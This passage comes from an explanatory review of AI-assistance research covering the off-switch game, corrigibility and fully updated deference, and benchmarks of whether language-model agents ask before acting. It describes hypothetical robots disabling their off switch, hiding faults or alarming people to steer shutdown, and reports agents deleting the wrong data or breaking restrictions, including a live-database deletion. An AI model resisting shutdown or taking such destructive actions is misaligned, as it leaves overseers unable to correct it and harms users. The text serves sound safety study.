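Hong and colleagues measure error by comparing the learned numbers with the true ones. For the two people who barely distinguish coffee from tea, the numbers are 0.01 and −0.01, so mistaking one person for the other is a tiny error. Skalse and Abate instead compare the rankings, which are opposite, so the same mistake is the largest error possible. If these people are almost indifferent, getting the wrong drink hardly matters to them, and Hong and colleagues' measure is the better guide. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses very carelessly would make the same choices,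 and getting the wrong drink would matter to her.

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the evidence best, which Skalse and Abate say is untrue of most real problems. Skalse and Abate, by contrast, look for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so a single contrived exception defeats it. They acknowledge that a shorter list of candidates might remove the exceptions. But the true reward function would still have to be on the list, and a shorter list is more likely to leave out something like the herbs.

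### Noticing a poor fit

Ordinary Bayesian updating compares candidate preferences only with one another, so a candidate can come out as most probable even if it explains the person's behaviour badly. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate both the person's preferences and β, a measure of how closely her behaviour follows them. If her behaviour looks close to random under every candidate, the estimate of β is low. The robot then treats her behaviour as weak evidence, and a designer can take the low value as a sign that the candidates leave something out.

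In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height. Suppose its only feature is the distance to a laptop, and it starts out thinking that she is equally likely to want the cup near the laptop or far from it. She can push the arm towards the laptop, away from it or down. If she wants the cup near, these are worth 1, −1 and 0.5 to her, because pushing down happens to bring the cup a little closer to the laptop. If she wants it far, the signs are reversed. One robot assumes that β is 3. The other gives equal probability to β = 3 and β = 0, where β = 0 means that her pushes have nothing to do with the laptop. After she pushes down, their beliefs are:

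| Pushes down so far | Robot that assumes β = 3: she wants the cup near the laptop | Robot that estimates β: she wants the cup near the laptop | Robot that estimates β: probability that β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 94% | 60% | 22% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 56% | 13% |

The robot that assumes β = 3 becomes almost certain of something unrelated to what she wants. The other robot becomes more and more confident that the laptop can't explain her pushes, and its belief about the laptop changes little.

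Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot can still mistake a missing feature for slight noise. In the earlier example of a woman on a calorie budget, the noisy-choice formula reproduced her share of rich drinks perfectly, so nothing would have looked wrong. A longer list of candidates makes a missing feature less likely, but it also makes some wrong candidate more likely to fit. The robot then needs many varied examples before it can rule out every candidate. Bobu and colleagues tested the method only on arm movements with a few features.

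A low β also doesn't show what is wrong. The person may care about something the robot can't represent, be clumsy, or have had fewer options than the robot's model includes. A well-chosen question can sometimes distinguish these explanations.

### Estimating people's biases and reliability

An assistant can start with a list of biases a person might have and learn which ones apply to her. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) does this by making suggestions and observing how the person responds. In the paper's model, she first picks the best action she can think of, then chooses between it and the assistant's suggestion according to the noisy-choice formula. The assistant updates its beliefs about her preferences and biases together, and it chooses suggestions partly to learn from her responses.

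Someone planning a day trip might reject a museum because she dislikes museums or because she overestimates how long it takes to get there. An assistant could help find out which by suggesting a museum next door. In trip-planning and stock-management experiments with simulated users, an assistant that inferred biases did better than one that didn't, and giving advice worked better than learning the person's preferences and then taking over. Advice is also fairly robust, because the person can reject a bad suggestion. But the assistant can recognise only biases from a preset list.

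Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, reversed the roles, so that the machine acts and an adviser makes suggestions. The machine doesn't know how reliable the adviser is, so it considers five possible values of β from 0 to 10 and updates their probabilities after each suggestion. In a simulated task about collecting rock samples, it scored as follows:

| How the machine treats suggestions | Poor adviser (β = 1) | Good adviser (β = 5) |
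|---|---|---|
| Receives none | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Takes no account of reliability | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Assumes β = 5 | 15.0 | 27.9 |
| Learns β as it goes | 23.6 | 27.8 |

A machine that assumed a poor adviser was good did worse than one with no adviser. A machine that learned the adviser's reliability avoided this, and with a good adviser it did almost as well as one that assumed the adviser was good. Asmar and Kochenderfer also let the machine allow for changes in reliability, such as when an adviser gets tired. The adviser's reliability never changed, but allowing for changes lowered the machine's score with the poor adviser only slightly, from 23.6 to 23.3.

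This machine had a large advantage because it already knew the reward function and could judge an adviser by how well the suggestions served that goal. An assistant that is still learning what someone wants can't check the person's choices this way. The simulated advisers also made exactly the kind of random mistakes that the machine's formula describes.

### What behaviour can't reveal

When the goal and the person's reliability are both unknown, the same choices can fit opposite goals. In the noisy-choice formula, the probability of each choice depends on β × value, which stays the same if β and every value change sign. The formula therefore gives the same probabilities for someone who prefers coffee and usually picks what she prefers as for someone who prefers tea and usually picks what she likes less. Assistants rule out the second explanation only because their designers assume that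 β isn't negative. Someone who has no preference and always repeats yesterday's choice could also produce the same record.

A preference for simple explanations can't replace that assumption, because the perverse tea drinker takes hardly more words to describe than the sensible coffee drinker. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an assistant can't learn both a person's preferences and how she acts on them from a single set of data just by looking for the simplest combination. According to Hong and colleagues, 2019 work by Shah and others found that people's biases are also hard to learn from their behaviour on several similar tasks without prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues add that an assistant that knows what kind of irrationality to expect can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

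An odd preference and a mistake can look identical. A woman who always takes the long way home may like walking by the river, or she may not know about the shortcut. An assistant won't find out which by watching her for another year, but it might by mentioning the shortcut. If she starts using it, she probably hadn't known about it. If she keeps to the river, she may like the view, or she may not trust the assistant's directions.

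## Whether uncertainty makes a machine check before it acts

A bad suggestion about the way home does little harm, because the person can ignore it. But an assistant that is about to delete her files or sell her shares ought to check first. Some researchers expect an assistant to do this even without a rule requiring it, as long as it is unsure what she wants. Critics answer that an assistant can be sure of what she wants and be wrong, in which case it will act without checking.

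### The off-switch game

The case for uncertainty rests on a small game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action that affects a person. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Both players receive whatever the action is worth to her, or 0 if it doesn't happen. She knows what the action is worth, but the robot has only a belief about it.

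Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is then worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she answers wrongly with probability e, then

value of asking = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

Asking is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, so the robot should consult even a rather unreliable person. If her answers were coin tosses, asking would be worth only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to lightning striking the robot. The chance of being shut down gives the robot a reason to wait only if shutdown is more likely when the action is bad.

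"The Off-Switch Game" proves that with a person who never errs, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Her decision reveals which it is, and if waiting does no harm, this extra information can't lower the average result of a sensible decision. Even a robot that is 99.9 per cent sure the action is good should therefore wait for her.

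A robot may stop asking for approval if the person it asks can make mistakes. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that an action is worth +10, with a 1 per cent chance that it is worth -20, and the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 9.7 on average and asking is worth 8.89, so the robot acts without asking. It would ask only someone who is wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

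The numbers follow a general rule. Let G be the chance that the action is good times how good it would be, and L the chance that it is bad times how bad it would be. The robot should ask when

e < (the smaller of G and L) / (G + L)

If the robot is 99 per cent sure but the possible harm is 900 instead of 20, L rises from 0.2 to 9, and the robot should ask anyone who errs less than 48 per cent of the time. So uncertainty makes this robot check before a consequential action, even when it is nearly sure, as long as it knows how bad the action could be.

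Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a person who follows the noisy-choice formula, so that she errs less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the benefit of waiting over its next-best option is

σ² × (how sharply her approval rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

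The second term is what the robot would lose by waiting if she overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because her decisions aren't random. Greater uncertainty therefore tends to favour waiting, while a strong opinion that the action is good or bad counts against it.

A robot designed to be less certain than its evidence warrants would ask more often, but it would also be worse at choosing which action to propose. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and forcing it to be more deferential reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from.

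The game also includes no penalty for asking. If the robot is 99.9 per cent sure, asking even a person who never errs raises the expected result by only 0.02, so even a small bother to her would be a reason not to ask.

### When there is nothing left to learn

As an assistant that learns well becomes more confident, it has less reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. A blog post about the dispute, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want paperclips.

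*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) contains an earlier version of the objection. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. In one example, programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to stop it, if need be, by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The system has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and a reason to resist anyone who tries to turn it off before it drugs people. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal.

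Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the two papers differ mainly in what they assume about the machine's beliefs, since Soares and colleagues consider a machine that can learn nothing more about what is valuable. Filan pointed out that a machine that learns from human behaviour will eventually learn all it can from that behaviour, and will then be in the same position.

An assistant might also stop deferring before it has learned everything, because it expects to learn more. With the original odds and a person who errs 10 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5.7. Suppose the assistant could disable its off switch, study the person's messages and purchases, and then judge the action for itself with a 5 per cent chance of error. That would be worth 6.35, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game excludes this possibility, because the robot can learn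 only from the person's decision.

Defenders of the approach can reply that she is better off in this example. If the assistant judges her interests more accurately than she does, it gets her more of what she wants, though she loses control over the decision. The question is then whether the assistant's confidence is justified. If it is 99 per cent sure when it should be 70 per cent sure, it acts alone and earns 1 on average, whereas asking would have earned 5.7.

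### What a single wrong sign can do

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how easily that confidence can be unjustified. In its example game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Only the person knows θ, and she advises the robot which action to take. The robot is properly uncertain about θ, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. With the plus sign, the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she advises.

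This causes a disaster in 5 per cent of games. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is −1.05. Letting her order a shutdown partway through doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates that carrying on is better. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here, since it assumes the robot's beliefs about her preferences are correct.

Carey then has the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid reaching the point where it must obey, it does so, and the average is negative again.

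Programmers could instead reward the robot for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in either direction. For example, suppose a robot's task is worth 10 to it and there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press the button. At a cost of 1 to the task, the robot can hide a fault, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or alarm people, which raises it to 90 per cent. Its expected scores are:

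| Reward for shutting down | Behaves normally | Hides the fault | Alarms people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot behaves normally when the reward for shutting down equals what it would have earned from the task. If the reward is smaller, the robot prevents people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is larger, the robot provokes them into pressing it. Carey finds this balance fragile, because a robot that gains even slightly from avoiding the button, perhaps by reusing its parts for something else, will avoid it.

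Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the program contains large errors. The robot must also have no reason to remove it. Carey thinks an assistance game could describe such a system, but he doesn't construct one.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which the robot in an assistance game is guaranteed to shut down when it should. The robot must know the person's values from its observations, see everything she sees, and control whether it shuts down. She must never ask for a shutdown that isn't needed. The guarantee depends on the robot having accurate knowledge, which Carey's faulty robot lacks.

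### Keeping the assistant uncertain

One reply to the problem of fully updated deference is that an assistant always has more to learn, because people change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences shift with age, hunger, habit and the way a question is asked. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it.

A small chance that a person's preferences will change is enough to keep an assistant asking. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that a weekly task is worth +10 to a woman rather than −20, that her view of the task has a 2 per cent chance of reversing each week, and that she answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Under the rule above, the assistant should ask once its confidence falls below about 94.7 per cent, which happens in the third week. If she says yes, its confidence returns to 99 per cent, and it asks again about three weeks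 later.

The assistant has to expect people's preferences to drift, though, including the preferences relevant to its task. The paperclip-making AI could always allow for changes in people's favourite colour and never ask about paperclips. Kanwal and Tran also emphasise that AI systems shape what people come to want. An assistant that scores well whenever its user approves could win that approval by changing the user's preferences instead of asking about them.

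Another reply is to give the assistant a range of possible goals wide enough to always include the true one. If the range includes the possibility that people dislike paperclips, the assistant will treat their protests as evidence of that dislike. Carey objects that the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that nobody can do the required calculations exactly. Programmers would have to use shortcuts, which would also need to be free of serious errors. A wider range still helps, as a longer version of the off-switch game shows.

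### When plain obedience does better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders one of ten actions in each round and a robot that either follows the order or does something else. The robot learns her preferences from the orders themselves. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's assumptions are right and she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that acts on its average estimate of her preferences does better than one that always obeys. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its eventual advantage, but the robot takes longer to reach that advantage because her orders are noisier evidence.

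When the researchers removed some features from the robot's list, it disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had simply obeyed. With irrelevant features added, the robot was more obedient than with the correct list, and still eventually gained the full advantage over simply obeying. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

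A missing feature can make the robot reject even the first order. Suppose the robot is an assistant that books hotel rooms and can represent only their size and price. It finds a small cheap room, a large expensive one, and one exactly halfway between them in size and price. If the person's reward is a weighted sum of size and price, one of the outer rooms always scores at least as well as the middle one. But she orders the middle room because it is the only quiet one. No weighting of size and price makes that room the single best choice, so the assistant treats her order as a mistake and books a different room.

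Whether a robot obeys a person also depends on how it infers her preferences. It can act on whichever preferences make her orders most likely, ignoring what it believed beforehand. Milli and colleagues prove that if the size of the preference weights is limited, this robot follows her first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best one. Misjudging how reliable she is doesn't change its actions, because the mistake only rescales the weights. The robot that is optimal when all its assumptions are right has neither property.

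The robot can use the first property to detect missing features. For the first ten rounds, it obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If the answer is often no, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

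Carey describes a robot that would pass this kind of test and still fail. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly because it can't detect when it has confused the two. Once the trial period ends, it may perform the bad action every time, which means it will never shut down if shutting down was the good action.

On AXRP, Filan contrasted "calculated deference", where the machine calculates whether to obey, with always obeying. Hadfield-Menell thought the choice depended on how well the designers had identified the relevant features. He thought they may have done this well enough for calculated deference in a self-driving car. Where they haven't, he would want the machine to just obey, at least for a long initial period.

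### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything she needs to judge the action, but real assistants often know things that their users don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an assistant with such private knowledge can have a reason to act without checking, even if the person never makes a mistake.

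In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has written code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which one it suits. Running the code is worth:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

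If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is then to say yes only if she has version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that loses 1 at worst, and asks only about the newer code, which could crash her computer.

Garber and colleagues prove that if everything useful the assistant sees is already available to the person, there is a best plan in which the assistant always defers. If the assistant knows everything useful that she knows, there is a best plan in which it never defers. Between those extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant ask less. For example, suppose she can see how old a computer is but not which script the assistant wants to run on it. All six combinations are equally likely:

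| | Script A | Script B |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +2 | +3 |
| Middle-aged computer | +6 | −4 |
| New computer | −10 | +2 |

At first, she can tell only whether the computer is old. The best plan is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to approve only on old computers, which earns 5/6 on average. If she learns to tell all three ages apart, the best plan is for her to approve on old and middle-aged computers, and for the assistant to ask about script A but run script B without asking. That earns 9/6. Her yes or no has to serve for both scripts, and her new knowledge is most useful for script A, so she tailors her answers to script A, which makes them less useful for deciding whether to run script B.

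The assistant can solve this by telling her which script it proposes. She can then make every decision, and the average rises to 13/6. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. But they also show that a limited ability to communicate can make the assistant defer less than it would with none. An assistant that asks "Shall I go ahead?" therefore needs to explain what it is about to do. These results concern the best plan the two could agree on, and a real user may not know her part of it.

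### Choices that only look like mistakes

An assistant will also ask a person less if it underestimates how rational she is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives one reason it might. Some options are incomparable to her, meaning that she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. If the assistant makes her choose anyway, as people usually must when they rate a language model's answers, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look less rational than she is.

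Suppose a third of an assistant's questions require a user to choose between options she can't compare. She answers these at random and gets 5 per cent of the rest wrong. If the assistant treats half of her random answers as errors, it will estimate her error rate at 20 per cent. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure that an action is worth +10, and otherwise expects −20, should ask someone who errs 5 per cent of the time but not someone who errs 20 per cent of the time. The forced choices would therefore lead the assistant not to ask her when it should. Letting her say "I can't compare these" would avoid this.

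Benavoli and colleagues also modify the off-switch game so that the person first states preferences, from which the robot learns what she values. They confirm that the robot stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If her rationality is limited, it does so only if it tracks its own uncertainty about her values. A model that outputs a single best guess doesn't track that uncertainty. Tracking it isn't sufficient, however, so an assistant that does may still decide not to ask.

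### Ranking shutdown above the task

Another response to fully updated deference is to build a machine that does not maximise a single quantity. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if obeying a shutdown order is worth any finite amount, a valuable enough task can outweigh it. A robot that gets 100 points for obeying would defy the order for a task worth 101. They propose giving the order lexical priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before considering the second. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the order, and considers the task only to break ties. This priority applies only when the human has given the order, so the robot has no general preference for being off.

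*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar design from an impossibility result. Soares and colleagues had asked for a machine that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't prevent the press, doesn't cause it, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its task well. The 2025 paper proves that no single reward can secure all five properties across a class of situations that includes some where the machine can rewrite its own reward. It instead uses several rewards in a fixed order of priority.

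If obeying an order has strict priority, the robot ranks its options first by their probability of obeying it. A one-in-a-million risk of missing the order then outweighs the whole task, and the robot may do nothing except watch for the signal. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but they then have to choose the threshold. The robot also has to recognise the order correctly, so this approach still needs something like Carey's verified module.

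### Asking before irreversible steps

Another line of research doesn't require the assistant to estimate an action's value. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that faces a situation at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. The learner's score is its probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, which is the product of its probabilities of avoiding one at each step.

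This is a much stricter standard than usual. Most learning theory guarantees only that the average loss per step will shrink. But a learner with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per step is almost certain to cause one within 10,000 steps. Keeping the total risk over those steps near 1 per cent requires a risk of about one in a million per step.

Plaut and colleagues first prove a negative result. In general, a learner must either keep asking at a steady rate for ever or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. It can do better under two further conditions:

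- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, borrowing the mentor's action from another situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
- The mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough for a learner to master if mistakes were harmless.

Their algorithm then does almost as well as the mentor. As the number of steps, T, grows, both its total shortfall and the share of steps on which it asks fall towards zero. The number of questions can still rise. If that number grew with the square root of T, for instance, the algorithm would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

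*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops this work and clarifies its guarantee. The expected shortfall is smaller for longer runs because the designer adjusts the algorithm to the length of the run, so the designer needs to know roughly how long the assistant will operate. The shortfall doesn't shrink from one step to the next within a run. The same approach can limit total irreversible damage, which suits harms that build up gradually.

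This learner could ask for help even if it were fully confident about the person's goals, because it decides when to ask based on what the mentor has already shown it. That protects it from some of the overconfidence that Carey describes, but not from missing features. If a quiet hotel room and a noisy one look identical to the learner, it will treat the mentor's advice about one as advice about the other, and the first condition will fail. The guarantee also depends on the mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the learner may cause one too.

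## Whether today's language-model assistants check before they act

The robot in the off-switch game and the learner that consults a mentor before a risky step both calculate whether to ask. Most AI assistants in use today are language models, which don't normally do this calculation. They keep no list of things the user might want with a probability for each. Whether they ask before acting depends largely on their training, an important part of which uses people's ratings of their answers.

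### How preference training hides disagreement

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same request. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, by fitting the noisy-choice formula with β = 1 to these comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when people's choices also depend on something the reward model can't see, such as who they are or what they had in mind. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, regardless of how much better or worse the answers are. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

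For example, suppose a user tells an assistant to delete the old backups. Of the people who would write this, 60 per cent mean the weekly backups and 40 per cent mean the monthly ones. Deleting the right set is worth 10 to them, deleting the wrong set is worth −50, and being asked first is worth 8. If each rater judges the answers by what she would have meant, the results are:

| Answer | Comparisons it wins | Learned score | Average value to users |
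|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weekly backups | 60% | 0.27 | −14 |
| Ask which backups | 50% | 0 | 8 |
| Delete the monthly backups | 40% | −0.27 | −26 |

The reward model ranks the more likely guess above the question, although asking is much better on average. Most raters prefer the guess by only 2 points, while the rest prefer the question by 58, but the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is.

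RLHF can also discourage questions because raters usually score one reply at a time, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out. The benefit of a question appears only in a later reply, after the user has answered it. Neither problem is inevitable, since raters may notice that a request is ambiguous and reward the question, and developers can tell them to.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, with a probability for each score. Developers can estimate how wide the range should be from raters' comparisons between answers. Deleting the weekly backups would win about 60 per cent of the time against good and bad answers alike, because some raters love it and others hate it, so its range would be wide. Asking a question would beat nearly all the bad answers and lose to nearly all the excellent ones, so its range would be narrow. A developer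 could then favour answers whose low scores are still acceptable, much as Alice's robot avoided the lava by planning for the worst case.

They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The new reward model detected the conflict without being told which standard each rater had used. When it ranked answers cautiously, it was much less likely to favour harmful answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. But a wide range shows only that raters disagreed, so an assistant would still have to ask this user which backups she meant.

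### How often agents notice that something is missing

Several research groups have tested whether agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, ask when their instructions are incomplete. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks that agents could do, removed one or two important details, and gave the agents a way to question a simulated user who knew those details. In 100 tasks that required a variety of online tools, these shares ended in success on at least one of three attempts:

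| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The perfect scores in the first column partly reflect selection, since Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that certain models had already solved. Asking reversed much of the drop in scores caused by the missing details, but no model in the table regained its original score.

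Models behaved differently when the task was to repair software. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent, and its success rate stayed at 79 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These rates vary between studies, even for the same models. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions on simulated office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues had recorded 87, 79 and 32 per cent on tasks from the same collection. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came, on average, 43 and 50 per cent of the way through their actions, by which time an agent may have done a lot of work based on a guess.

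### Missing goals and missing limits

Newer models still have trouble with incomplete instructions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, with four harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools. Each of 48 tasks came in a complete version and six incomplete ones. Averaged over all the models and harnesses, the results included these:

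| What was wrong with the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent usually gets stuck if it doesn't know what to produce, but if it doesn't know what it mustn't touch, it can finish the job without noticing anything wrong. Similarly, a robot can push a box exactly where it intended without learning that its owner wanted the box elsewhere.

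The row for ambiguous restrictions is a fairer test than the last row, because nobody can be expected to follow a rule they haven't heard. In one scheduling task with an ambiguous restriction, the instructions prohibited the use of clearly secret material but described tools for reading personal profiles as resources for the job, so an agent had some reason to ask whether those profiles were off limits. Across all the tasks of this kind, agents broke the intended rules in more than half of their runs.

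Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped, because nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. They assigned each run that included a question the average result that the same system achieved with full instructions. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the restrictions were missing. Agents rarely asked about restrictions, so answering their questions would do little to prevent violations.

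The harness made a large difference to how often agents asked questions. With a harness called NullClaw, they asked in 26.6 per cent of the tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent for the other three. The two GPT models had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete but the lowest when they were incomplete.

### Whether higher stakes make agents more careful

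In the off-switch game, a robot has more reason to ask when a mistake would do more harm. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents show this caution. They wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting old versions of a program or rolling back a release, based on real incidents and documented software behaviour. Each task came in 32 wordings, which varied how clearly the user stated the action, how clearly she identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system.

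The agents, which included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, acted on the wrong thing or went further than they should have in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which they acted. (The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs.) They acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. They acted almost as often when there were signs that a mistake would spread widely.

This clearly departs from what the off-switch calculation recommends. However, Ji and colleagues ran the agents in a mode that requires no approval for individual steps, which an agent might reasonably take as encouragement to proceed. People also use this mode outside the laboratory. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups.

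### Needless questions

An agent that asked about everything would avoid many of these mistakes but soon tire its users, so it needs to know which details would change what it should do. Current agents are poor at this. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, and withheld some of the facts. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded similar but made no difference. By asking questions, the models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the important facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the irrelevant ones.

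The models' initial plans were unworkable in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when the models had all the facts from the start.

Pu and colleagues measured how the benefit of questions declines as an agent asks more of them. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of its user and counted its questions over 300 attempts. Its score for partial progress was 39.3 when it couldn't ask anything, and rose by these amounts when it could:

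| What the model knew about its user | Questions asked | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing in particular | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Sitting with the model and waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 124 questions to the busy user added about 0.13 points each. Going from 186 to 266 questions added only about 0.03 points per extra question. So the model can limit its questions when the user is known to be busy, but it then misses some useful answers.

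A language model that judged the transcripts found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in 38 per cent of the attempts in which it asked any. Pu and colleagues didn't assign a value to the user's time, so their results can't show which model struck the best balance between asking and acting.

### Training models to ask

Rewarding a model for the outcome of a whole conversation can encourage it to ask useful questions. In the backup example, a model that guesses that the user means the weekly backups would earn −14 on average, while one that asks and then deletes the right set would earn 8. Training on outcomes therefore rewards asking, even though most raters would have preferred the guess. Such training usually needs a simulated user to answer the model's questions.

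Simulated users can know more than real ones would. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses this in software repair by training models to ask questions that are relevant to the task and that a typical user can answer. Someone who reports that a button doesn't work can say what she expected it to do, but she may not know which part of the program controls it. A model trained with a simulated user who could see the code might learn to ask her which part it is.

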